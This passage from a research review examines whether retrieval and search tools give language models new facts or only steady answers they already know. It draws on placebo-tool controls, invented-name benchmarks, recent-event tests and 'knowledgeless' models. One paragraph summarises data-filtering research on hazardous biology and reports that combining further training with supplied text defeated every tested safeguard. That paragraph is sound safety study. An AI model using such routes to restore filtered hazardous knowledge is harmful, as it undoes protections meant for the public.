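The most direct control for stabilisation is to have the model write a passage about the question, then give it that passage in place of a retrieved one. The model reads relevant text and does extra computation, but receives no outside information. If its own passages help as much as retrieved ones on the same questions, answering those questions did not require outside information.

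The method dates from 2022, when Yu, Iter and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to write a background document and then answer the question from it (*Generate rather than Retrieve*). *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, published a month later, described a similar method in which the model recites relevant text from memory, and reported promising results for three models on three sets of questions.

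Yu and colleagues compared documents written by InstructGPT with results from Google and from DPR, a Wikipedia search system already trained on these question sets. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer.

| Text supplied | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Model's own document | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
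| Google | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |

On Natural Questions, documents from Google added 7.9 points and documents the model wrote itself added 7.1. Without the second figure, Google's gain could easily have been mistaken for the effect of new knowledge. But as with majority voting, similar gains do not mean that both methods corrected the same questions. When Yu and colleagues gave a smaller, fine-tuned model both kinds of document, its average score was 5.7 points higher than with DPR's documents alone and 4.4 points higher than with InstructGPT's alone, so each source contributed something the other did not.

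Some of that contribution was probably new information. The fine-tuned model scored 50.1% on Natural Questions with Wikipedia passages and 45.6% with documents written by InstructGPT. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to questions whose answers change over time, and InstructGPT could not write about events after its training.

Text written by a model can also have an unfair advantage because it addresses the question directly. For a question about which city Zeus was the patron god of, DPR retrieved a passage about the ancient Olympic Games that mentioned a sanctuary at Olympia, while InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia. Both passages contain the expected answer, but it is much easier to find in the second. Even if a model does better with its own passages than with retrieved ones, the retrieved passages may still contain facts the model lacks.

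*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to search agents. The models write a search query, then write the search results themselves, and continue until they have an answer. Fan and colleagues trained the models to do this with reinforcement learning, then replaced the invented results with real ones without further training. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over six sets of questions. In the last column, the models could make up to three real searches per question.

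| Model | Step-by-step reasoning, before training | Own search results, after training | Real search results, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 47.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 12.8 points when it was trained and wrote its own search results, without any outside text. Most of this kind of gain may come from the training. Llama-3.1-8B reached 38.6% after reinforcement learning with ordinary reasoning, and 43.1% when it also wrote search results.

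The last two columns are a better test of retrieval, because the model and its training are the same in both. Real results added 17.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so they probably contained many facts that it could not reliably recall. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.6 points, but the search may still have given it some new facts, because its score rose from 35.2% to 39.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with real results because they differed from the text it had learned to write.

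A model may also know a fact that is missing from the passage it writes, because each passage is only one sample. The model may also write something false and base its answer on it. Before its training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 87.2% of the questions in Bamboogle, another set of multi-step questions, at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, it answered 54.4% correctly in a single attempt. Some of the additional successes may be lucky guesses, but a fair comparison with retrieval should still include several passages written by the model.

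### Retrieving text the model has already seen

Researchers can also fill the tool's index with the model's own training data. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) compared such an index with one built from new text and found that the value of retrieval depends partly on whether the text was in the model's training data.

Even so, a gain from familiar text is not always stabilisation. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem, in which models learn a fact in a form they cannot use for a different task. They can often use the fact when the sentence stating it is in their context. In the paper's experiments, retrieving the relevant training examples overcame many of these failures. If a model never gives the answer without the retrieved sentence, the gain is supply under the definitions used here, even though the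 sentence was in its training data.

### Tools that provide the same information

Models often have more than one tool, and emptying one of them may have little effect if another provides the same information. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.2 translate 400 mathematical statements into Lean with every combination of three tools. These were a search tool that mainly looked up names and definitions in Lean's library, a compiler that checked the code and returned error messages, and a smaller model that wrote a first draft. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and a language model judged that it meant the same as the original.

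| Other tools available | Faithful without search | Faithful with search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 33.00% | 13.25 |
| Drafting model | 24.50% | 36.00% | 11.50 |
| Compiler | 61.25% | 62.00% | 0.75 |
| Compiler and drafting model | 58.75% | 60.50% | 1.75 |

Search added an average of 12.4 points without the compiler and only 1.2 with it. Both tools used the same installed copy of Lean and its library. If the model invents the name of a definition, it can find the mistake by searching for the name or by reading the compiler's error message. When both tools were available, search mostly saved the model some trial and error with the compiler. In the runs without the drafting model, adding search cut the number of compiler calls from 1,496 to 1,050.

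Testing search only alongside the compiler would show that the model hardly needed to get the information from search, but not whether it needed the information at all, because the compiler also supplied it. To find that out, a researcher would have to remove the information from both tools.

The first row also reflects a change of procedure, because the model without tools had only one attempt at each translation. In the second row, the model could take several turns with or without search, so the 11.5-point gain is a cleaner estimate of the effect of search. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues call search a "stabilizer" because it makes the results more consistent, but they did not test whether the model could already produce the names it looked up. Some of the gain may well come from search supplying new knowledge.

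### When the placebo itself does harm

A model may score the same with a real tool and a placebo because both made it worse, so equal scores do not always mean that the real content was unnecessary. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined questions that small models had answered correctly without retrieval. Adding ordinary search results reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 100% to 36.0%. Adding passages chosen to contain the answer reduced it to 43.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who compared only these two conditions might conclude that the content barely mattered and miss that both had reduced accuracy.

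Ordinary search results lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 51.2 points on the questions it could already answer and raised it by 8.0 points on the rest. The model could already answer 18.5% of the questions, so its overall score fell by about 3 points (0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2). The search may still have supplied some new answers.

An empty tool can likewise keep a model from giving answers it knows. In the experiment by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of only 2.9 on HotpotQA when its searches returned no evidence. When Fan and colleagues asked it HotpotQA questions directly, 21.0% of its answers matched exactly, and F1 is normally at least as high as the exact-match score. The two studies used different samples of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of the model's 36.2-point gain with the real tool over the empty one could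 therefore be answers it would have given if asked directly. Researchers can detect this by also running a closed-book baseline. If the model scores much lower with the empty tool than it does closed-book, the difference between the empty and real tools will overstate what retrieval added.

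## Can the test be run on facts the model cannot know?

Researchers can ask questions whose answers a model has had little or no chance to learn, instead of sampling it repeatedly to find out what it can already answer. For example, if a company exists only in a set of invented documents, the model cannot recall who founded it. If the model then answers correctly with a retrieval tool, either the tool supplied the information or the model guessed.

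Researchers have several ways to find or make such questions, and each has its own weakness.

| Subject of the questions | Why the model should not know the answers | How it might still get some right |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or renamed people, places and things | No training text mentions them | A name or number gives away the real original |
| New software interfaces | They came out after the model's training | They resemble older interfaces |
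| Recent events | They happened after the model's training | The outcome was easy to predict |
| Ordinary facts that developers kept out of training | The model never saw the text | The filter missed some of it |

LiveBrowseComp, a test for search agents, uses recent facts. Gashkov and colleagues masked Wikidata codes with invented identifiers, but their prompts still contained real names such as Skype.

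### The same questions with real and invented names

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) replaced the names as well. They built two matching collections of about 6,300 documents, one about real people, places and organisations and the other about invented ones. Both contain the same 161,000 facts, with different names and dates.

The facts came from Wikidata. A language model gave each named thing a new name of the same type, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. Related names still matched, so if Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Gu and colleagues also shifted every date by the same amount. They left out figures such as heights and populations, because a height of 8,848 metres identifies Everest even under another name. The language model wrote the invented documents first, so that it couldn't add facts it remembered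 about the real subjects. It then put the real names back to create the second collection.

The two collections share 1,200 paired questions, each of which combines facts from several documents. One asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, which is George Vancouver. Its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan, who was born in the invented city of Metronis. Gu and colleagues define a model's knowledge advantage as the difference between its scores on the two sets:

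knowledge advantage = score on real names − score on invented names

The models answered closed-book, after a single search, and with a method that alternates between searching and reasoning. In a fourth condition, they received ten documents that included all the ones they needed. The table shows F1 scores.

| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Advantage | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Advantage |
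|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Single search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Alternating search and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Right documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

Without documents, both models scored almost zero on the invented names. A single search raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.2 to 24.4, so almost all of that gain came from new knowledge in the retrieved documents.

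The single search helped slightly more with real names than with invented ones. For GPT-5-mini, it added 28.2 points on real names and 24.2 on invented ones, widening the knowledge advantage by 4.0 points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the advantage widened by 1.3 points. This is surprising because the models already knew some of the real answers and so had less to gain.

One explanation is that retrieval helps most when the model already knows the subject. If the search finds only the page about Ryan Reynolds, the model can read that he was born in Vancouver and recall who the city is named after. For Derek Veylan, the model needs both the page about him and the page about his birthplace. Gu and colleagues conclude that a single search reinforces the model's reliance on what it already knows.

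But the search itself also found fewer of the needed documents when the names were invented. For GPT-5-mini, the top five results contained 45.0% of them, compared with 56.1% when the names were real. The search system uses a language model to index the documents, and that model may handle familiar names better.

This difference is large enough to explain the widening. If GPT-5-mini's score on invented names rose in proportion to the share of documents found, a search as good as the one on real names would raise it from 24.4 to about 30.4. The advantage would then be 19.4 points, less than in the closed-book test. The calculation is rough, but the other conditions support this explanation. When the models received the right documents, they did slightly better on invented names. When they alternated between searching and reasoning, the search found more of the documents about invented subjects,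 and the advantage fell below its closed-book level by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini.

The widening may also be partly chance. Most individual scores have a 95% interval of 2 to 3 points on either side, so a change of 1.3 points means little by itself. But the advantage also widened for two other models, by 5.3 and 1.7 points.

A second task avoids the search system. The model starts on one page and has to reach another within 30 steps by following links. In one condition it sees only the links on each page, and in the other it also sees the text. Adding the text raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 50.8% to 52.3% with real names, and from 19.8% to 30.6% with invented ones. For all six models tested, the text helped more with invented names, where the models had less prior knowledge to use.

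Subtracting the gain on invented names from the gain on real ones would measure stabilisation only if the tool supplied the same amount in both cases. With real names, the model needs fewer new facts, and the search finds more of the documents. For GPT-5-mini with a single search, the difference is 28.2 − 24.2, or 4.0 points, which could therefore be far from the true amount of stabilisation.

### Software interfaces newer than the model

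Renaming is unnecessary if the subject is new enough. The *NovelAPIBench* tasks require functions added to or changed in Python libraries since December 2023. Retrieval raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate on these tasks from under 1% to 51.0%.

The release date alone did not guarantee a low baseline, because the model came out in September 2024 and its training data may have included some of the functions. The researchers therefore ran it three times on each of 2,329 candidate tasks without documentation and removed the 184 it solved at least once. Further checks left 1,670 tasks.

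In a fresh baseline run on these tasks, the model's pass@5 was 2.1%. When the researchers put the right documentation directly into the prompt, pass@5 rose to 86.0%. The baseline is far too low for stabilisation to explain much of the gain.

Failed searches also provide a control. With the fullest material, the search missed the right function on 378 tasks and returned documentation for other functions, much like a placebo tool. The model solved 1.9% of these tasks, compared with 60.1% of the same tasks when it received the right documentation. The missing information, rather than the difficulty of the tasks, must therefore have caused most of the failures.

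The documentation partly served to name the function that the test required. The task descriptions don't name it, and a solution that does the job another way fails. Without documentation, the model failed 83.1% of the tasks because it never called the required function, for example because it chose a different one or wrote its own code. Giving it only the name raised its success rate to 20.4%. A score near zero therefore shows only that the model did not use the new function, and it might still have been able to write a working program without it.

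Even with a baseline near zero, the size of the gain depends on the model's skill as well as the tool. The researchers trained Qwen on tasks with documentation included, then tested it on 348 tasks involving functions it had not trained on. With the right documentation, training raised its success rate from 71.3% to 85.3%. Without it, training raised the rate only from 0.3% to 1.7%. Training taught the model to use documentation better but hardly reduced its need for it.

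### Searching an invented future

Search agents have to find several facts before they can answer, so it is harder to build a complete set of documents for them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, replaced the search engine with a language model. Their benchmark has 1,608 questions about real subjects, such as footballers, singers and companies, set in an invented future. Another language model wrote the facts needed to answer each question. The simulated search engine returns four news snippets per query, which contain a fact only if the query is for a single piece of information. Broad queries return only vague commentary.

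The table compares the model's scores when it received all the facts to its scores when it had to search for them without guidance on writing queries.

| Model | Correct with all facts supplied | Correct with search | Share of needed facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 82.5% | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Youtu Agent 7B | 67.9% | 5.5% | 0.7% |

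The models could use the facts once they had them, but their searches found only a small share. Chen and colleagues conclude that models often write queries that are too broad and stop searching too early. Advice on writing narrower queries raised Qwen3-32B's score from 18.4% to 27.2%. On ordinary questions, this weakness can go unnoticed because a model that stops searching early may already know the rest.

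The test has no closed-book baseline, and the results suggest that a model without search would score above zero. When its instructions included worked examples of good queries, Youtu Agent almost stopped searching, averaging 0.02 queries per question, but it still answered 5.5% of the questions correctly. One question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund would get more playing time from young players transferred between them in two future seasons. A model that can't know the answer can still guess the right club half the time.

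Guessing may inflate the scores of stronger models too. On questions that required at least 11 facts, Gemini 3 Pro found an average of 2.2% of the facts but answered 10.0% of the questions correctly. A closed-book run would measure how many questions the model answers correctly without search.

### Models made ignorant on purpose

Developers can remove real facts from a model's training text, instead of inventing new ones, and then test the model on ordinary questions. For *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues trained small models in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on the original text, and the other on a copy in which software had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with labels such as PERSON184. Each label stayed the same throughout a document, so the model could still learn how sentences about a person fit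 together. The researchers then trained both models further on examples from each test.

The table shows the accuracy of a pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. LAMA tests individual facts, and SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Test and model | Closed-book | With a relevant passage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, standard | 27.3% | 36.6% | 9.3 |
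| LAMA, knowledgeless | 2.1% | 42.4% | 40.3 |
| SQuAD, standard | 24.7% | 47.7% | 23.0 |
| SQuAD, knowledgeless | 1.1% | 53.8% | 52.7 |

On LAMA, the passages added 40.3 points for the model that knew almost nothing, but only 9.3 points for the standard model. The smaller gain alone is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information the passages contained.

The knowledgeless model also did better with passages from a Wikipedia search, scoring 44.9 on Natural Questions against 35.7 for the standard model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on the text it is given. However, they replaced the names in the questions and passages with labels too, which may have made the task easier by making the possible answers stand out. When they left the real names in FEVER, the fact-checking test, the knowledgeless model's score fell from 93.8 to 89.6. They did not report this comparison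 for tests such as Natural Questions, where the answer is often a name.

The method also leaves the model some other ways to reach a correct answer. The software missed an estimated 10 to 13% of names, and it left dates and numbers in place. In one analysis, the knowledgeless model had an F1 score of 62.7 even when the search missed the passage marked as containing the answer, whereas failed searches reduced scores to near zero for the new software functions. Other passages may have contained the same information, or the questions may have been easy to guess.

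Researchers can't easily make an existing model ignorant in this way. When Cohen and colleagues continued training a standard model on text with the names replaced, its average closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. A model trained on such text from the start scored 2.9%. The experiment therefore requires training a new model, which is one reason these models are so small.

Safety researchers have used a similar approach to keep hazardous knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about a hazardous area of biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, with no loss of general ability. It was also hard to teach them the subject through further training, even on as many as 300 million tokens.

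But the filtered models could still understand and use the missing information when it was in their context, so a search tool could restore much of what filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards, although none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge partly with four-option questions. On these, guessing should get 25% right, so any gain from supplied text should be measured from 25%, not from zero.

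### Applying the results to ordinary questions

Tests on facts a model cannot know can show that a tool is able to supply knowledge, but not that it does so on ordinary questions. For example, a search engine might raise a model's score on questions about invented companies from 0% to 50%, but raise its score on famous companies by 10 points solely by making its answers more consistent.

Researchers can make a better estimate by combining such a test with repeated sampling. Suppose a tool lets a model answer half the questions about invented subjects, and without the tool the model gets 30% of a set of ordinary questions wrong on every one of many attempts. If the tool works equally well on that 30%, it should supply the answers to about 15% of the whole set. If accuracy on the whole set rises by 25 points, the other 10 points probably come from stabilisation.

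The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the tool works equally well in both cases. Gu and colleagues found that their search system missed more documents about invented subjects, which would make the 15% estimate too low. But the models also read documents about invented subjects slightly better, perhaps because no memories interfered, which would make the estimate too high. Testing the search system separately on each kind of question would show how much to adjust the estimate.

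Tests based on real facts also go out of date. MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions released in 2021, was meant to require the accompanying documents. Gu and colleagues note that Llama-3.3-70B, a late-2024 model, scores over 26 F1 without them. Models may also learn missing facts quickly once those facts are added to training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes 7-billion-parameter models trained without data on capital cities or without most Rust code. When the missing data was restored, they learned these subjects from a fraction of the tokens that a new model needed.

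Invented facts last longer, but they can also enter training data if researchers publish them. Gu and colleagues can generate new names automatically, and the *NovelAPIBench* researchers can repeat their selection for each new model and library version. As the future football seasons in Chen and colleagues' questions take place, models will also learn about real transfers that contradict the invented ones. A model might then fail because it answers from memory, even if the search results contained everything it needed.

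## Do search agents find answers or check guesses they already have?

A search agent writes its own queries over several turns. It can reach a correct answer by following leads until it learns something new, or by guessing from memory and looking for a page that confirms the guess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, concludes that agents rely heavily on guessing and confirming. The researchers call this reliance intrinsic knowledge dependence.

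The evidence comes from three experiments, mainly with questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that describe something obscure through several vague clues. The researchers then wrote new questions about recent events, which models should not be able to answer from memory.

### Answers without any search

The first experiment tested six models without tools, giving them four attempts at each question in BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% over the 24 pairs of model and benchmark and averaged 38.9%. The table shows two of the models on BrowseComp, and its last column is the sum of the other two.

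| Model | Pass@4 without tools | Gain from tools | Pass@4 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 | 69.8% |

With tools, the two models score within about three points of each other, but MiniMax can produce more than twice as many of the answers without searching. Ranking search agents by final score would not show this difference.

But the comparison between the two models isn't quite fair, because the researchers turned off DeepSeek's thinking in the closed-book test and left MiniMax's at its default. If DeepSeek could think when it had the tools, some of its 49.4-point gain may come from thinking. A model that fails all four attempts could still have a success rate of up to 53%, by the same 95% limit as before, so some of both models' gains may be stabilisation.

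Some of the closed-book answers may also be memorised from the test itself. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. A model that memorised a leaked answer can produce it without search, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a new question.

A model that can answer a question without searching might still find the answer by reading when it has a search engine. The closed-book scores therefore show how often agents could have guessed the answer and then confirmed it, but not how often they did.

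### Searches with the key documents removed

The second experiment tested what agents do when they can search but can't confirm anything. It used a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) assembled for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. Human annotators had marked the documents that contain evidence for each question, including the "gold" documents that contain the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* deleted all of these from the search index, leaving irrelevant documents and hard negatives, which look relevant but don't help.

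| Model | Pass@4, closed-book | Pass@4, searching without the key documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search engine than with none. The researchers argue that a robust agent would ignore the useless results and keep its own plausible answer. They conclude that agents use search more to confirm their guesses than to discover evidence.

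But an agent searching only for evidence would also do badly here, because there was none to find. The drop shows that agents often fail to give answers they could have given from memory, which has at least two other explanations. One is that the hard negatives misled them. The experiments with placebo tools showed that related but unhelpful pages can do more damage than an empty reply.

The other possibility is that the agents declined to guess. The closed-book instructions told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search instructions told them to cross-check credible sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". A model with a correct guess but no page to support it might follow both sets of instructions by answering in the closed-book condition and abstaining in the search condition.

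Other experiments suggest that search systems often refuse to answer in this situation. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets and tested two search systems. On average, they refused to answer 76.7% and 82.8% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 12.8% and 8.3%. Refusing was the desired behaviour in that study, but a refusal counts as a failure in an accuracy score.

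Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found that on-topic passages that do not contain the answer make some models much more likely to abstain. They tested four models on BrowseComp-Plus questions. Gemma 4 31B's abstention rate rose from 8.5% of responses without passages to 57.8% with them, and Qwen3.5-35B's rose from 2.0% to 41.8%. The rate hardly changed for the other two models. The comparison is rough because every prompt without passages included a suggested wrong answer, while some of the prompts with passages did not.

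*LiveBrowseComp* could separate these explanations by asking each agent for two answers, one that its sources support and one that is its own best guess. If the best guesses were about as accurate as the closed-book answers, the agents still had their knowledge but were declining to use it. If the guesses were much less accurate, the documents had probably misled the agents.

### Where the queries come from

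In the third experiment, the researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. If it appeared in the model's reasoning before it appeared in any retrieved document, they classed the query as model-originated. More than half of each model's queries fell into this category, and the share rose above 60% later in the search.

This measure may overstate how much agents rely on memory. Suppose an agent reads that a film director was born in the capital of Peru, then searches for directors from Lima. The word "Lima" first appears in the agent's reasoning, but the clue came from the page. *AgentIR* (2026), which presents a search system for such agents, notes that agents use both their own knowledge and earlier results to infer what to search for next.

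The opposite measure has a similar weakness. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million search requests, calculates the share of new query terms that appear in earlier results. It cautions that this overlap does not prove the agent used those results, because the agent might have produced the same words without them.

A query can also come from the model's memory without containing a guess at the final answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) removed the pages that answered each question and used a search tool that also deleted any other passage containing the answer. This extra deletion affected 27–36% of Claude's searches and 18–24% of Qwen's, a difference the paper attributes to Claude often searching for an answer it already suspected. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions are easier to answer from memory than BrowseComp's.

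Starting from a guess can be a good way to search. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a question that asks for a state's bird, with clues that include population growth of 2.1% and the year in which the governor married. Kimi K2.6 took candidates from memory, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and searched to check them one by one against the clues. It ruled out the wrong ones this way until it reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird.

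GLM 5.1 failed on the same question because it stuck to a bad guess. It took a clue about a neighbouring country to mean that the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted every other clue to fit that guess. It answered with the Himalayan monal.

How much checking helps depends on how well it rejects wrong guesses. Suppose a model's guesses are right 10% of the time, a search confirms 90% of the right ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, and the agent makes independent guesses until one passes. Its accuracy will be:

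(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

If the search confirms half of the wrong guesses, accuracy reaches only 17%. The improvement from 10% to 67% counts as stabilisation under the definitions used here, because the model could already produce the right answer. But the improvement still depends on outside information, since the model could not identify the right guess without it. Checking guesses can therefore account for much of a search agent's usefulness.

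Pagadala and colleagues tested whether models give up wrong guesses. They took a wrong answer that each model had given closed-book, placed it in the conversation as the model's own confident statement, and supplied passages containing the right answer. Three of the four models repeated the wrong answer in 0.6 to 3.0% of responses, while the fourth, Nemotron-3-Nano, repeated it in 27.5%. Most of these models therefore did more than confirm their earlier guesses, at least when they were given the evidence.

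The models kept wrong guesses more often when they had to find the evidence themselves. In searches on 100 questions, suggesting a wrong answer raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Nemotron never retrieved the gold page in the 21 searches that ended with the suggested answer. Qwen3.5 retrieved it in eight of its ten such searches but opened it in only three.

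*LiveBrowseComp* also found that agents often ignore useful results. After an agent retrieved a supporting document, evidence from it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25 to 32% of the time. These figures may overstate how much needed evidence agents fail to use, because some results repeat earlier ones. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, 20 to 29% of search steps returned only evidence that the agent had already retrieved, so it had little reason to mention it again.

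An experiment by Pagadala and colleagues gives stronger evidence of the problem. They placed a page with the decisive evidence at the top of the first search results, but both agents opened such a page in fewer than half of their searches.

### Questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* then introduced 335 questions for which a model's memory should be of little use. The questions started from recent entries in six databases covering news, films, video games, software security flaws, sport and earthquakes, and excluded widely reported events. Each question has at least one clue that depends on a fact from the previous 90 days. Reviewers rejected a question if they found older pages that could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

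Without search, all 11 models scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts. The new test is therefore good evidence that agents can find answers they do not already have. MiniMax M2.5 had the lowest score with search, but search still accounted for at least 26 of its 28 points. On BrowseComp, it had produced 44.5% of the answers without searching.

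The scores are much lower than on BrowseComp, though. The researchers put the drop at roughly 25 to 40 points, but in their full results it ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 28.6. They attribute the drop to the models no longer being able to use memory as an aid. As support, they report that people who had to try for at least two hours before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted and 31% of the new ones.

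That comparison makes it unlikely that the new questions are simply harder, but it doesn't rule out every other cause. Recent, little-known pages may be harder to find through the one commercial search service the agents used. Leaked answers may also have raised the BrowseComp scores.

If memory were the main cause of the drop in scores, models that knew more of the answers to BrowseComp, the earlier test, should have dropped more. The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score on BrowseComp was almost twice GLM 5.1's (44.5% against 23.3%), but its score with search fell slightly less (32.4 points against 34.1). DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits the explanation better, with a low closed-book score and a drop of 23.1 points.

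The researchers also say that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on the new test. The rank correlation between the two is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, that difference could easily be chance, and 0.74 is still a fairly strong correlation.

The new questions don't completely prevent an agent from using its memory, because only one clue has to be recent. For example, one question describes a security flaw published in 2026 and then asks when a related flaw occurred in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, so an agent might remember it once the search has identified the tool.

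*EvoBrowseComp* has a stricter rule that the final answer must rest on information from 2026. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on its 400 English questions. The 12 models scored between 0% and 9.0% without tools and between 16.5% and 46.2% with them. GLM-5 scored 39.2% with tools, compared with 62.0% on BrowseComp.

Part of this gap may come from the test's limit of 40 tool calls. At its highest thinking setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. An agent can therefore score low on recent questions because it runs out of tool calls, rather than because its memory no longer helps.

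### What finding the key document shows

Liu and colleagues' results at first seem to contradict the view that agents mostly confirm what they know. They ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search system and instructions. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2%. Each comparison is between agents facing the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

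Liu and colleagues conclude that agents almost never succeed from memory alone. But in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, three of their six agents, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 22.5 to 25.5% of questions closed-book within four attempts.

Both results can hold because knowing the answer makes the document easier to find. An agent that suspects the answer can search for it by name, so it will usually find the document. Suppose an agent already knows the answers to 25 of 100 questions. It finds the key document for 24 of these and answers all 24 correctly. It also finds the document for 46 of the other 75 questions and answers 28 of them correctly. It therefore answers 52 of 70 questions (74%) correctly when it finds the document, and at most 1 of 30 when it doesn't. An agent that knew none of the answers in advance could have the same success rates.

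Pagadala and colleagues showed that this happens by giving agents the correct answer as a tentative guess before they searched.

| Agent and suggestion | Gold documents retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 50.4% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5, correct answer | 57.9% | 46% |
| Nemotron, none | 24.6% | 13% |
| Nemotron, correct answer | 35.2% | 34% |

The suggestion helped both agents find the document, although neither found it every time. They still failed more than half of the questions after seeing the right answer. Some of these searches ended without a usable answer, but in others the agent may have dropped a correct guess that it could not confirm.

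That would also explain why agents without the gold document were right only 2.2% of the time. This figure measures how often they gave a correct answer without finding the document, which can be much lower than how often they could have given one. The same three models scored a similar 2.3 to 9.4% in *LiveBrowseComp* after the researchers deleted the key documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate skill at writing queries from the benefit of prior knowledge in writing them.

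Supplying the document avoids this problem, because the agent no longer has to find it. Pagadala and colleagues tested two agents on about 25 questions that each had previously answered wrong closed-book, giving them either a decisive passage or a neutral one at the start of the search. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points more than the neutral one for Qwen3.5 and by 22.4 points more for Nemotron. The passage's content mattered, whether it supplied a missing answer or overturned a wrong one.

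Nemotron gained less partly because it sometimes failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 searches, it had the decisive passage from the beginning but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned no answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 cases where it gave a readable answer.

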